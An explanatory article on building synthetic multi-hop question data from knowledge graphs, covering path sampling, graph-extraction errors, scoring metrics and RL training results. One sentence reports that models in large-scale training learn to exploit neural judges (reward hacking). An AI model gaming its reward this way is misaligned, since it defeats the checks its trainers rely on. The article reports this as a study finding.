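# Synthetic reasoning data from knowledge graphs: sampling paths, scoring questions, and testing whether training on them helps

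## What the method is and the terms needed to follow it

Synthetic reasoning data from knowledge graphs consists of questions that a program generates for training or testing language models. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. The program picks a starting point, follows several links, and passes the path to a language model, which writes a question meant to require every fact on the path. The answer is the thing at the end of the path, so it is already known. Researchers first used these questions mostly to test question-answering systems, but since 2025 they have increasingly used them to train language models.

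### Graphs, paths and hops

Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, define a knowledge graph as a set of entities (nodes) joined by directed relations. Each fact is a triple made up of a first entity, a relation and a second entity, as in (Paris, capital-of, France). A path is a chain of triples in which each one starts where the previous one ended, and each triple is one hop. Their example of a 3-hop path runs from Marie Curie to the Sorbonne, where she studied, then to Paris, then to France.

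Real graphs are too large to print, so the examples from here on use a small invented one. In it, Ada Novak is a person, Lumen Labs and Vireo are companies, Orlec is a city and Vesna is a country.

| First entity | Relation | Second entity |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Novak | founded | Lumen Labs |
| Ada Novak | studied at | Tarn University |
| Lumen Labs | based in | Orlec |
| Lumen Labs | acquired | Vireo |
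| Tarn University | located in | Orlec |
| Orlec | located in | Vesna |
| Vireo | makes | detectors |

One path goes from Ada Novak to Lumen Labs to Vireo to detectors. It gives the 3-hop question "What does the firm that Ada Novak's company acquired make?", and the answer is detectors. The question names neither Lumen Labs nor Vireo, so the solver has to work out both. A question meant to require two or more facts in this way is called a multi-hop question.

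A question can have a shortcut, which is a way to reach the correct answer without following the intended path. Suppose the question is "In which country is the company that Ada Novak founded?" and the path runs through Lumen Labs and Orlec to Vesna. Someone who had never heard of Lumen Labs, but knew that Novak studied at Tarn University, might correctly guess Vesna. In a graph of realistic size, Vesna would also be a hub, a node with very many links, and many paths would lead to it.

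### Why a known answer is worth so much

The demand for such questions comes largely from reinforcement learning (RL). In the form relevant here, a model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported that the average score of its model R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL training. The model had no worked solutions to copy, and its reward depended only on a correct final answer and on keeping to a set output format.

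DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules for these checks rather than a second neural network, because it had found that models in large-scale training learn to exploit neural judges, a failure known as reward hacking. Such rules need something definite to check against, such as the final number in a math problem or a suite of tests for a program. A question about a contract or a disease usually has neither, unless someone has fixed the answer in advance. Generating the question from a path through a knowledge graph does this, because the path determines the answer.

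The RL algorithm that recurs in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of attempts, 64 in that work and 16 in DeepSeek-R1. Every attempt receives a reward, for instance 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the algorithm turns the reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

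A positive advantage raises the probability of the text in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. To keep the changes gradual, the method caps the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the model. Older methods train a separate network to estimate how good each attempt is. GRPO doesn't need one because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others on the same question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

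Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the Ada Novak question end in "detectors". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +3.87, so a correct attempt has more influence on training when successes are rare. The share of attempts that succeed, here 25%, is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 0% or 100%, all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question in that round. *RePO* (2025) describes this loss of signal on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. Anyone generating questions therefore has to consider difficulty, which depends as much on the model being trained as on the question. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues,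 2026) recommends mixing easy questions, so that the model finds some rewards early, with hard ones that extend what it can do.

### Why people do not write enough of them

Good multi-hop questions are hard to write by hand. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, found it counterproductive to give crowd workers arbitrary sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, because most sets do not support a sensible question that connects the paragraphs. They had to select linked pairs of articles first. They also explicitly asked for questions that needed both paragraphs, but still set aside 18,089 of the 112,779 questions they collected as mostly single-hop. Longer chains are harder still. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) notes that the number of possible combinations explodes as hops increase.

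Writing questions on specialist subjects also means paying experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys willing to help train AI. The rate is for such work in general, not specifically for writing multi-hop questions, but it allows a rough estimate. If a lawyer at that rate took 15 minutes per question, each question would cost $100. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, generated 80,000 training examples from legal contracts. At $100 each, that many lawyer-written questions would cost $8 million.

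Asking a language model to invent the questions from memory is cheaper, but the model's errors can end up in the answers. Kabra and colleagues give this as one reason for seeking an alternative. A knowledge graph supplies facts from outside the model, though the answers are only as reliable as the graph.

### The stages, and three ways to train on the result

The pipeline usually starts with a graph, which the researchers either take ready-made or extract from documents. A program chooses starting nodes and paths. A language model called the teacher turns each path into a question and an answer, often with a reasoning trace, a written step-by-step solution. If the format is multiple choice, the teacher also writes the wrong options, called distractors. In reading tasks, the same word refers to irrelevant passages placed beside the useful ones. Some pipelines then make the question harder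 to look up by replacing names and dates with vaguer descriptions, which is called obfuscation. For example, "Ada Novak" might become "a graduate of Tarn University". Filters discard faulty candidates, and the share that survives is the yield. The researchers may also estimate difficulty, commonly from a model's pass rate. They then train another model, the student, on the remaining examples and test whether it has improved. The most informative tests include an external benchmark, a test set that the same pipeline did not make.

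Training can take three forms, each needing different data from the pipeline. Continued pretraining needs only text, since the model keeps learning to predict the next word, as in its ordinary training. In one *DeepSeekMath* experiment, training on 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text raised a small model's score on a set of grade-school word problems from 2.9% to 20.5%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to reproduce given answers or traces. Dedhia and colleagues used SFT on 24,000 medical questions, each with a trace. The student copies even unsound traces, so the quality of the teacher's reasoning matters directly. RL needs only questions and checkable answers, because the student writes its own reasoning, but if an answer in the data is wrong, the student will be rewarded for wrong reasoning.

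### How to score an answer

The strictest common score is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference. Token F1 is more lenient and measures overlap in words. Precision is the share of the words in the given answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the given answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

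If the reference is "Tarn University" and a model answers "Tarn", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. "Tarn University in Orlec" also scores about 0.67 because its precision is 0.5, although nothing in it is false. F1 therefore depends on wording as well as truth, and Chen and colleagues warn that it can reward an answer's length and its similarity to the teacher's style.

The test conditions matter as much as the score. A model may have to answer from memory alone (a closed-book test) or may be given documents to consult (an open-book test).

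### From test sets to training material

The earliest datasets of this type were tests. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains about a million generated questions on 100,000 computer-drawn images. Each image has a scene graph, whose nodes are the objects in the picture and whose links are their spatial relations, and each question has a small program that computes the answer from that graph. *GQA* (2019) extended the approach to photographs. For text, *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) took triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and removed the last entity from each. It then followed links between Wikipedia articles to collect documents from which a reader could work out the missing entity.

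HotpotQA (2018) was partly a reaction against this. Yang and colleagues objected that a knowledge graph is incomplete and that its fixed list of relations limits what a question can ask, so they had people write the questions. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, returned to Wikidata and filled templates to make 2WikiMultihopQA's 192,606 questions, each with the triples that justify its answer. By then, other researchers had shown that many HotpotQA questions could be solved with shortcuts. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues responded with *MuSiQue* (2021, final version 2022), a dataset of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. They composed these from single-hop questions and filtered them so that later steps would depend on earlier ones.

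These sets also had training portions (HotpotQA's has about 90,000 questions), but researchers usually used them to train a system for the same benchmark it would be tested on. A few researchers had already used rules to compose questions as extra training data, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. After 2024, once RL on checkable answers was established, laboratories and universities began generating questions to improve general-purpose models and testing for improvement on benchmarks from other sources. Dedhia and colleagues did this for medicine. *HopChain* (2026) did it for images, using chained questions whose final answer is a number so that a program can check it during RL.

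### Teaching facts and teaching a skill

Training on questions from a graph can teach new facts, the skill of combining facts, or both, and it is often unclear from a higher test score which of these the student has learned. A student trained on the invented graph might know, closed-book, that Lumen Labs acquired Vireo. If it has also become better at combining facts, it should do better on an unfamiliar graph about other people and companies, as long as it is given the documents. Dedhia and colleagues want their model to learn both the basic facts of medicine and how to combine them.

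Kabra and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the skill can improve without new knowledge. They trained small models by RL on questions about randomly generated fictional worlds, which contain no facts useful in the real one. They then tested the models open-book on real questions, including those of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The F1 scores of one 0.6-billion-parameter model rose by 56% to 131% relative to their starting values. The training method mattered, however. SFT on solutions to the synthetic puzzles improved performance on the puzzles but not on the real benchmarks.

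The legal experiment by Chen and colleagues had a very different result. SFT on their 80,000 examples raised closed-book Token F1 from 21.66% to 38.58% on questions about contracts held out of training. The gain on HotpotQA was only about 0.56%, so there is little sign of a general skill. New facts are also unlikely to explain the legal gain, since the student had never seen the test contracts, although similar clauses recur across contracts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the student had mainly adapted to the style of legal answers. A model can thus gain about 17 points on questions resembling its training data without clearly having learned a general skill or new facts.

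## Building a knowledge graph from documents

Some researchers use a knowledge graph that people have already checked, because the generated answers are only as reliable as the graph. When no such graph exists, they extract one from documents, usually with a language model.

### The kinds of graph in use

In medicine, the standard expert-curated resource is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines many medical vocabularies. Its relations have fixed meanings, and it treats different names for a disease as one concept, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share a node. Its coverage is a weakness. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked up 117,317 terms that a language model had found in diabetes papers and matched only about 48% of them to UMLS, although some of the others may have been poorly chosen terms rather than gaps in UMLS.

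Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, covers far more subjects and has over 118 million entities. Each entity has its own identifier, which keeps two people with the same name apart. But *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes Wikidata and similar public graphs as far from complete, with many missing relations. These gaps can lead to ambiguous questions. If Ada Novak founded two companies and the graph lists only one, a question about "the company she founded" has two correct answers, and the training data will treat one as wrong.

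Hyperlinks between pages form a simpler graph, in which each page is a node. A program can collect the links without a language model, and each link comes with the text around it. The links have no labels, however. The page on Lumen Labs might link to Orlec because the company has its offices there or because it once held a conference there, so whoever writes the question has to work out the relation from the text. (The legal experiment described earlier used yet another kind of link, between related keywords in contracts.)

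A language model can extract a graph from almost any collection of documents. In *Omne-R1*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) extracted graphs in 20 domains, from agriculture to fiction, and generated about 73,600 questions from them. They caution that an answer counts as correct only within its own graph. This matters less for their model, which looks up facts in that same graph, than it would for a student model that has to answer medical questions from memory.

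A knowledge graph can also be built without documents. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) asked GPT-5.1 for facts about one entity, then about the entities in those facts, and so on. They collected 38.4 million triples for $6,992 in model fees. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were absent from Wikidata. However, the triples have no links to sources, and the graph repeats GPT-5.1's errors and outdated facts.

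### From a passage to a set of triples

Extraction starts with splitting the documents into short passages, or chunks, because models tend to miss facts in long texts. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, processed research papers on children's mental well-being three sentences at a time. They also gave the model the three preceding sentences, because a short passage often refers to something mentioned earlier. In one paper, "this association" meant the association between television viewing at 12 months of age and cognitive skills at four and a half years. Without the earlier text, the graph would contain a node named only "this association".

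The model then identifies the entities in each passage and the relations between them. KGGen uses two calls, the first to list the entities and the second to extract triples that use them. Some pipelines let the model make up names for the relations, while others supply a fixed list.

Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, give an example of triples extracted from a passage in a paper on gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. The passage names diabetes as the most common known cause and lists several symptoms. The triples include (diabetes mellitus, cause_of, gastroparesis) and (vomiting, associated_finding_of, delayed gastric emptying). None of the triples in the example records the passage's warning that severe symptoms do not always go with slow emptying.

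The next step is to merge different names for the same thing. KGGen gives a model the full list of entities and asks for one group of equivalent names, such as "New York City" and "NYC". A second call checks the group, and the process repeats until the model finds no more groups. The program can then remove duplicate triples, including many that previously differed only in their names. In the gastroparesis graph, removing exact duplicates reduced 6,900 triples to 6,018.

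Each triple should keep a pointer to its source passage throughout construction, so that a person or another model can compare a doubtful triple with the original text. Fonseka and Jha store a passage identifier with every triple and also use it to attach supporting triples during training.

### How the steps fail

The invented graph from the previous section can illustrate four common errors.

| Error | What enters the graph | Effect on the questions |
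|---|---|---|
| Two people merged | Ada Novak and a footballer, A. Novak, share a node | "Which company did the former striker found?" has the answer Lumen Labs |
| One person split | "Dr Novak", who won a prize, is a separate node from Ada Novak | No path leads from the prize to Lumen Labs |
| Relation reversed | Vireo acquired Lumen Labs | "Which company did Vireo acquire?" has a false answer |
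| Condition lost | Lumen Labs is based in Orlec, without the words "until 2020" | "Where is Lumen Labs based?" has an outdated answer |

The standard names for the first two errors are false merges and false splits. False merges create paths that should not exist, while false splits mostly remove usable ones. *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (2026) illustrates the risk of splitting with breast cancer, which has a different name in each of four medical vocabularies. A search for drugs linked to one name will miss those linked to the others. In *CORE-KG* (2025), which concerns legal cases on human smuggling, the same person could appear as both "Y." and "A.Y."

 

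Matching names letter by letter merges different entities that share a name and fails to merge different names for the same entity. Hu and colleagues give the example of Munich, the name of both a film and a city. If the two share a node, the triples (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich) and (Munich, located in, Bavaria) form a path that places an actor's film in southern Germany. To prevent this, they show a model each new triple alongside the five most similar existing entities, with short descriptions, and the model either picks a match or creates a new entity. In hand-checked samples, 98 of 100 merges between identical names were right, as were 91 of 100 between different names. A version that relied on names alone listed 365 members of the Eurozone, and the improved version listed 30, still more than the actual 21.

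Reversed relations are common in medical extraction. Belova and colleagues found a triple in which a stroke caused a paradoxical embolism, a clot that crosses from the veins to the arteries, when the clot actually causes the stroke. Models also use relations incorrectly. For example, one triple gave "urban area" as the finding site of diabetes, although a finding site in UMLS is a part of the body.

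Lost conditions are harder to spot because the triple may be true in general. Parekh, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering*, give the example of lisinopril, a common first treatment for high blood pressure that is unsafe for patients with narrowed arteries to both kidneys. They stored such conditions on the links and blocked any link that a patient's details ruled out. On 100 questions of this type, GPT-5.2 scored 82% by exact match when the system used the conditions and 57% when it ignored them. *Wikontic* (2025) also attaches qualifiers, such as dates and places, to triples.

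### Measured extraction quality

Published quality figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), the best of seven open models had F1 scores of about 50% with a basic prompt. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports problems in 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples. F1 falls when a model misses something, whereas the 2.4% counts only errors in the triples it extracted.

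Mo and colleagues designed the MINE benchmark to measure what extraction misses. It contains 100 articles of about 1,000 words, with 15 facts from each. A model judges whether each fact can be inferred from the relevant part of the graph. KGGen preserved 66% of the facts, Microsoft's GraphRAG 48%, and the older OpenIE 30%. *SocraticKG* (2026) later reached 96.3% by turning documents into question-answer pairs before extracting triples.

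An accurate graph may still be of little use for multi-hop questions if its nodes are poorly connected. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested seven models, using GPT-4.1 to rate the accuracy of their triples from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 4.83, but the largest connected part of its graph held only 0.4% of its 10,307 nodes, or about 40. Many nodes were long phrases that occurred only once. Splitting compound phrases and linking them to broader concepts raised the largest connected part's share of nodes to 2% for GPT-5.4 and 73% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More connections are not always better, because some may be spurious.

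### GraphMERT

Belova and colleagues built GraphMERT, a model with only 80 million parameters, to extract reliable graphs from specialist text. They trained it on 350,000 diabetes abstracts and 28,533 UMLS triples to teach it the language of the field and the proper use of 28 relations. Given a passage, a first entity and a relation, GraphMERT predicts 20 likely words or word pieces for the second entity. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, assembles these into a phrase, and a filter discards triples that are not close enough in meaning to the passage. The process reduced 1.76 million candidates to 109,293 unique triples.

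For comparison, Belova and colleagues had Qwen3-32B extract a graph by itself and took a sample of triples from Grok 4 Fast, a much larger model. Their factuality score is the share of triples that a judge model accepts as well formed, informative and supported by the source passage.

| Source of the triples | Qwen3-32B as judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GraphMERT | 69.8% | 79.7% |
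| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.4% | 73.3% |

After a model removed invalid triples, GraphMERT's score under the Qwen judge rose to 76.9% and the baseline's to 55.6%. Belova and colleagues conclude that practitioners should avoid graphs generated by general language models in fields such as medicine and law. The Grok results make that hard to accept as a general rule. Grok scored higher than GraphMERT under one judge, and it scored lower under Gemini because Gemini gave no clear verdict on 18.7% of its triples. Among triples with a verdict, Gemini accepted about 90% of Grok's and 81% of GraphMERT's.

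The judges are also questionable, because in a separate test of whether triples used their relations properly, the Qwen judge approved 68.7% of GraphMERT's triples but only 53.4% of the expert-curated ones from UMLS. In a practical test, a model answering 69 diabetes questions scored 59.4% with GraphMERT's graph and 50.2% with the baseline's, a difference of about six questions. Belova and colleagues had used the same questions to choose their filter settings.

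### How errors compound along a path

A path is correct only if every triple in it is correct. If a fraction p of triples are correct and errors are independent, a fraction p^k of k-hop paths are correct. For example, if 90% of triples are correct, about 73% of three-hop paths are correct (0.9^3 ≈ 0.73).

| Share of triples that are right | 3-hop paths fully right | 5-hop paths fully right |
|---|---|---|
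| 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 69.8% (GraphMERT's score) | 34% | 17% |
| 40.2% (the Qwen3-32B baseline's score) | 6% | 1% |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, since the judge could reject a triple for being uninformative as well as for being false. They still show why it helps to clean a graph before sampling paths. Raising GraphMERT's score from 69.8% to 76.9% would increase the share of correct 3-hop paths from 34% to 45%. For 90% of 5-hop paths to be correct, about 98% of triples would have to be correct.

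Real errors are not independent. Belova and colleagues found the same malformed triples recurring in different passages, and a model that applies a relation incorrectly in one passage is likely to do so throughout the graph. If each hop has a 10% chance of being wrong, the share of correct 3-hop paths can range from 70%, if no path has more than one error, to 90%, if the errors always occur together on the same paths.

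False merges can lower the share further. In the Munich example, both triples are true of the thing their source describes, so checking them one at a time would not reveal that they were wrongly joined. A merged node has the links of everything merged into it, so randomly chosen paths are more likely to pass through it than through an ordinary node. The error rate along sampled paths can therefore be well above the error rate across all the graph's triples.

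## Choosing paths through the graph

A program has to choose which chains of facts in the graph to turn into questions. Choosing at random is simple, but it tends to produce many questions with the same few answers.

### The basic random walk

Dedhia and colleagues use this procedure on their medical graph:

1. Choose a starting node.
2. List every outgoing link that leads to a node not yet on the path.
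3. Pick one of these links, giving each the same probability, and add its triple to the path.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the new node until the path has the required number of hops.

Step 2 stops the path from looping. If the list is empty, the walk has reached a dead end, and the program has to discard the path or try again.

On the invented graph, a walk from Ada Novak goes first to Lumen Labs or to Tarn University, each with probability 1/2. Lumen Labs has two outgoing links, to Orlec and to Vireo, while Tarn University has only one, to Orlec. The probability of being in Orlec after two hops is therefore

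1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4

A third hop completes one of three paths:

| Path from Ada Novak | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tarn University → Orlec → Vesna | 1/2 |
| Lumen Labs → Orlec → Vesna | 1/4 |
| Lumen Labs → Vireo → detectors | 1/4 |

"Vesna" would be the answer to three quarters of the 3-hop questions about Ada Novak, so a student that always answered "Vesna" would score 75% on them.

Drawing from all the paths with equal probability helps only a little, since two of the three still end in Vesna. The number of two-hop paths with a given node in the middle is roughly its incoming links multiplied by its outgoing links. A node with three of each has about 9 such paths, and a hub with 100 of each has about 10,000.

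The same pull exists in real graphs, where *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) describes random walks converging on general nodes such as "United States" and "Song". Its walks retrieve documents rather than generate questions, but the cause is the same. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) used random walks on Wikidata5M, a small subset of Wikidata, to make about 10 million questions for each length from one to four hops. Its example path runs from Marie Curie to France, her country of citizenship, then to the head of government, François Bayrou, and then to his birthplace, Bordères. A walk from any other French citizen could take the same last two hops and reach the same answer.

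The Curie path also drifts off topic, because only her citizenship connects her to Bayrou's birthplace. *ChartWalker* (2026) argues against unconstrained walks because they soon reach weakly related entities, which makes it hard to write a coherent question about the path.

### Correcting the walk

One remedy is to vary the starting point. Dedhia and colleagues count how often each node has occurred in the questions so far and choose the next start with a probability proportional to

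weight = 1 ÷ (times used + 1)

An unused node has a weight of 1 and a node used four times has a weight of 0.2, so the program is five times as likely to start from the unused one. This spreads the questions over more of the graph, but the weights affect only the first node. The program still chooses later hops uniformly, and they can lead to the same hub. On the invented graph, a two-hop walk passes through Orlec with probability 3/4 if it starts from Ada Novak, 1/2 from Lumen Labs and 1 from Tarn University.

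Other pipelines exclude or penalise hubs directly. *SearchEyes* (2026), which generates questions about images and text, excludes nodes with more than 500 links, bans 47 "meta-level" relations and samples paths of three to five hops. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026) penalises the best-connected 1% of nodes, about 92 of the 9,187 in a graph extracted from a textbook. A penalty is safer than a ban in a specialist field, where a node may have many links because it is a central concept rather than a vague one.

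Nodes with very few links cause problems too. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) let the walk continue only to nodes with four to eight outgoing links. They reason that nodes with more links tend to be popular, which makes answers predictable, while nodes with fewer make the path hard to extend. However, this rule can miss hubs like Orlec and Vesna, which attract walks through their incoming links. For example, it would allow a country with six outgoing links and 100,000 incoming ones.

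A program can also avoid certain relations. Stephen and Jha give less weight to "associated with", "located in" and "part of", which give little information about causes. If a program banned "located in" from the invented graph, the only 3-hop path left from Ada Novak would be the one to detectors. The ban would remove the easy answer Vesna, but it would also remove every question about which country a city is in and make Tarn University a dead end.

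Stephen and Jha also discard any path whose two ends have a direct link. If the invented graph also recorded that Ada Novak lives in Vesna, that fact alone would make it easy to guess the answer to a question that leads from her to Vesna through Lumen Labs and Orlec. The rule would not discard a path because of the shortcut through Tarn University, which takes more than one hop.

The last common control is path length. Dedhia and colleagues sample paths of one, two or three hops with equal probability. They found that longer paths often ran through weak or meaningless relations and led to less coherent questions, so they kept the few good long paths for their test set. Lu and colleagues want questions that take a lot of searching, so they sample paths of five to nine steps. To keep these coherent, they have a language model choose the most relevant next node from the permitted candidates.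 This requires a model at every step, whereas a plain random walk needs one only to write the question.

### Shapes other than chains

A chain is one way to combine facts. The invented graph contains examples of three others, if the program is allowed to follow links in both directions.

| Shape | Structure | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each fact leads to the next | In which country is the city where Lumen Labs has its base? | Vesna |
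| Star | Several single facts meet at the answer | Which company did Ada Novak found that later acquired Vireo? | Lumen Labs |
| Tree | Branches meet, and at least one has several hops | Which company acquired a maker of detectors and has a former Tarn University student as its founder? | Lumen Labs |
| Cycle | The links lead back to where they began | Who founded a company in the city where she had studied? | Ada Novak |

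The basic walk can't produce the last three because it never branches and never returns to a node. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build stars and trees by working backwards from the answer. They choose a Wikidata entity with a moderate number of links and have a teacher write a one-hop question about it, such as "Which company acquired Vireo?" They then replace a name in the question with a description, which gives "Which company acquired the maker of detectors?" The answer is still Lumen Labs, and the list of supporting triples grows by one. They make at most two such replacements. A description may fit several entities (other firms may make detectors), so they run each finished question as a query on the whole graph and reject it if it has too many answers.

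Extra branches do not always make a question harder. In the star question in the table, Ada Novak founded only one company, so the clue about Vireo is unnecessary. Sun and colleagues discard a question if some of its named entities narrow the answer as far as all of them together. The star question would be worth keeping if Novak had founded several companies and several companies had bought a stake in Vireo, but only Lumen Labs was in both groups.

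Of Sun and colleagues' 6,588 final questions, 67.6% have more than one branch. The most common shape is a star with three branches (18.4%), followed by the 3-hop chain (16.5%), and none contain cycles. The method takes a lot of compute, using 20,000 starting entities and 115,184 calls to the teacher, or about 17.5 calls for each question kept. It is unclear whether branching improves the training data, because their comparisons varied the source of the questions rather than their shape.

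### Finding the path before writing the question

All these methods start from labelled relations, which ordinary text doesn't have. One alternative is to show a teacher model several passages and ask it to find a connection and write a question in a single step. Chen and colleagues argue that this overloads the teacher when the text is repetitive and full of cross-references, as contracts are. When they gave it randomly assembled chains, only 22.0% of the results passed their checks. Their method, Graph-Constrained Semantic Chain Synthesis, uses a program to find the path, so the teacher only has to write the question.

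The method first splits each contract at its own boundaries, such as articles and clauses. A language model extracts keywords from each piece, along with short questions and answers about them. Each question-answer pair must make sense on its own, so the instructions forbid phrases like "the preceding clause". The 357 training contracts yielded 69,654 pairs and 46,401 distinct keywords.

An embedding model then converts each keyword, together with up to two of its question-answer pairs, into a vector of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two keywords is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

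From each keyword, the program considers the 100 most similar others and keeps up to five that satisfy these rules:

| Rule for the next keyword | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the current keyword from 0.70 to 0.90 | Stay related without repeating the same clause |
| Similarity to the current keyword below 0.95 | Exclude near-synonyms |
| Similarity to the keyword before the current one below 0.75, or below 0.70 further along | Avoid going back and forth |
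| Similarity to the first keyword at least 0.50 | Stay on the original subject |
| Wording not too close to any earlier keyword | Avoid repeats |

The 0.95 rule has no effect because the 0.90 limit already excludes everything that rule would exclude. The search continues until no keyword qualifies or the chain has eight keywords. The program drops any chain that is only the beginning of a longer one.

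### Why each hop needs more than a minimum similarity

It might seem that a chain will stay on its subject if every hop has a similarity of at least 0.70. Chen and colleagues prove that it need not. A similarity of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6°. If two such hops turn in the same direction, the third keyword is about 91.1° from the first, and their similarity is

2 × 0.70² − 1 = −0.02

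The two ends can therefore be unrelated after only two hops. Chen and colleagues derive the same bound geometrically. If two of the three similarities are 0.70, the third can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1.

This is the worst case, but drift is also likely in less extreme ones. If the second hop turned in a random direction, the expected similarity between the ends would be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, just below the 0.50 limit. With all the rules applied, the average similarity in the training chains was 0.76 between neighbouring keywords and 0.61 between the two ends of a chain.

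Without the upper limit of 0.90, a whole chain could stay within one cluster, because contracts repeat standard wording and many of their keywords form tight clusters. A similarity of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 25.8°. If every member of a cluster lies within 12.9° of its centre, any two members are less than 25.8° apart and too similar for a hop, so the next keyword must come from outside the cluster. Chen and colleagues found that 87.8% of the 5,313 clusters in their contracts were this small.

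These rules ensure that neighbouring facts have related subjects, but not that a question needs every fact. A clause on termination and a clause on late payment may be similar enough for a hop even if neither affects the other. Chen and colleagues leave testing whether each hop is necessary to future work.

### Results on contracts

The program found 85,499 training chains, and the teacher turned 80,799 of them (94.5%) into accepted examples, with up to three retries. The checks test whether the output has the required structure and whether its references to the source facts have a valid form, but not whether the answer is correct. The higher yield therefore means that the teacher more often produced the required format from these chains, and doesn't show that the questions are better.

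Raising the yield from 22.0% to 94.5% still cuts the attempts needed for 80,000 examples from about 364,000 to about 85,000. Chen and colleagues report that more attempts would not have helped with random chains anyway, because the number of usable examples levelled off at about 18,000.

They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it closed-book on questions about other contracts.

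| Training data | Examples | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.66% |
| Random chains | 18,000 | 22.51% |
| Constrained chains | 18,000 | 22.66% |
| Constrained chains | 20,000 | 22.60% |
| Constrained chains | 80,000 | 38.58% |

The choice of teacher made little difference. Gemini generated the training and test questions behind these figures, and a student trained on DeepSeek's questions scored 38.27% on the same test. The gain therefore does not come only from imitating one teacher's style, although both teachers followed the same instructions.

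The student barely improved outside the pipeline's own test. Besides the 0.56-point gain on HotpotQA mentioned earlier, Token F1 rose by 0.51 points on MuSiQue, which could easily be due to chance. These closed-book tests don't measure the skill of combining facts well, since training on contracts doesn't teach facts about films or cities. But the student didn't improve on four existing legal tasks either, averaging 91.90% before training and 91.71% after.

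Chen and colleagues also found that the student had learned the citation format but not which sources to cite. Each answer in the training data refers to its supporting facts by number. After training, the share of answers with a correctly formatted citation rose from 53.98% to 89.04%, but the share of correct source numbers that the student gave fell slightly, from 2.74% to 2.34%. A low share is expected in a closed-book test, because the numbers for unseen contracts are arbitrary. But when Chen and colleagues added relevant contract clauses to the prompt, only 8.25% of answers contained a citation, and Token F1 fell to 28.35%. The student had apparently learned to end a certain kind of answer with a citation, and it stopped doing so when the prompt looked different.

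Adding 20,000 open-book examples to the training data raised open-book Token F1 to 45.55%, but still only 20.57% of the open-book answers contained a citation. Chen and colleagues warn against using the closed-book system where a non-expert might mistake its invented citations for real ones.

### Does the quality of the paths matter?

Random and constrained chains gave nearly the same score at 18,000 examples, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the improvement at 80,000 came from more data, not better chains. The experiment does not establish this, because both students trained on 18,000 examples scored within about one point of the untrained model, which is too small an effect to show which chains work better.

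The training settings make this explanation plausible. Each student saw its data once, in batches of 64, so 18,000 examples gave about 281 training steps and 80,000 gave 1,250. The larger dataset provided 4.4 times as many examples and training steps, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

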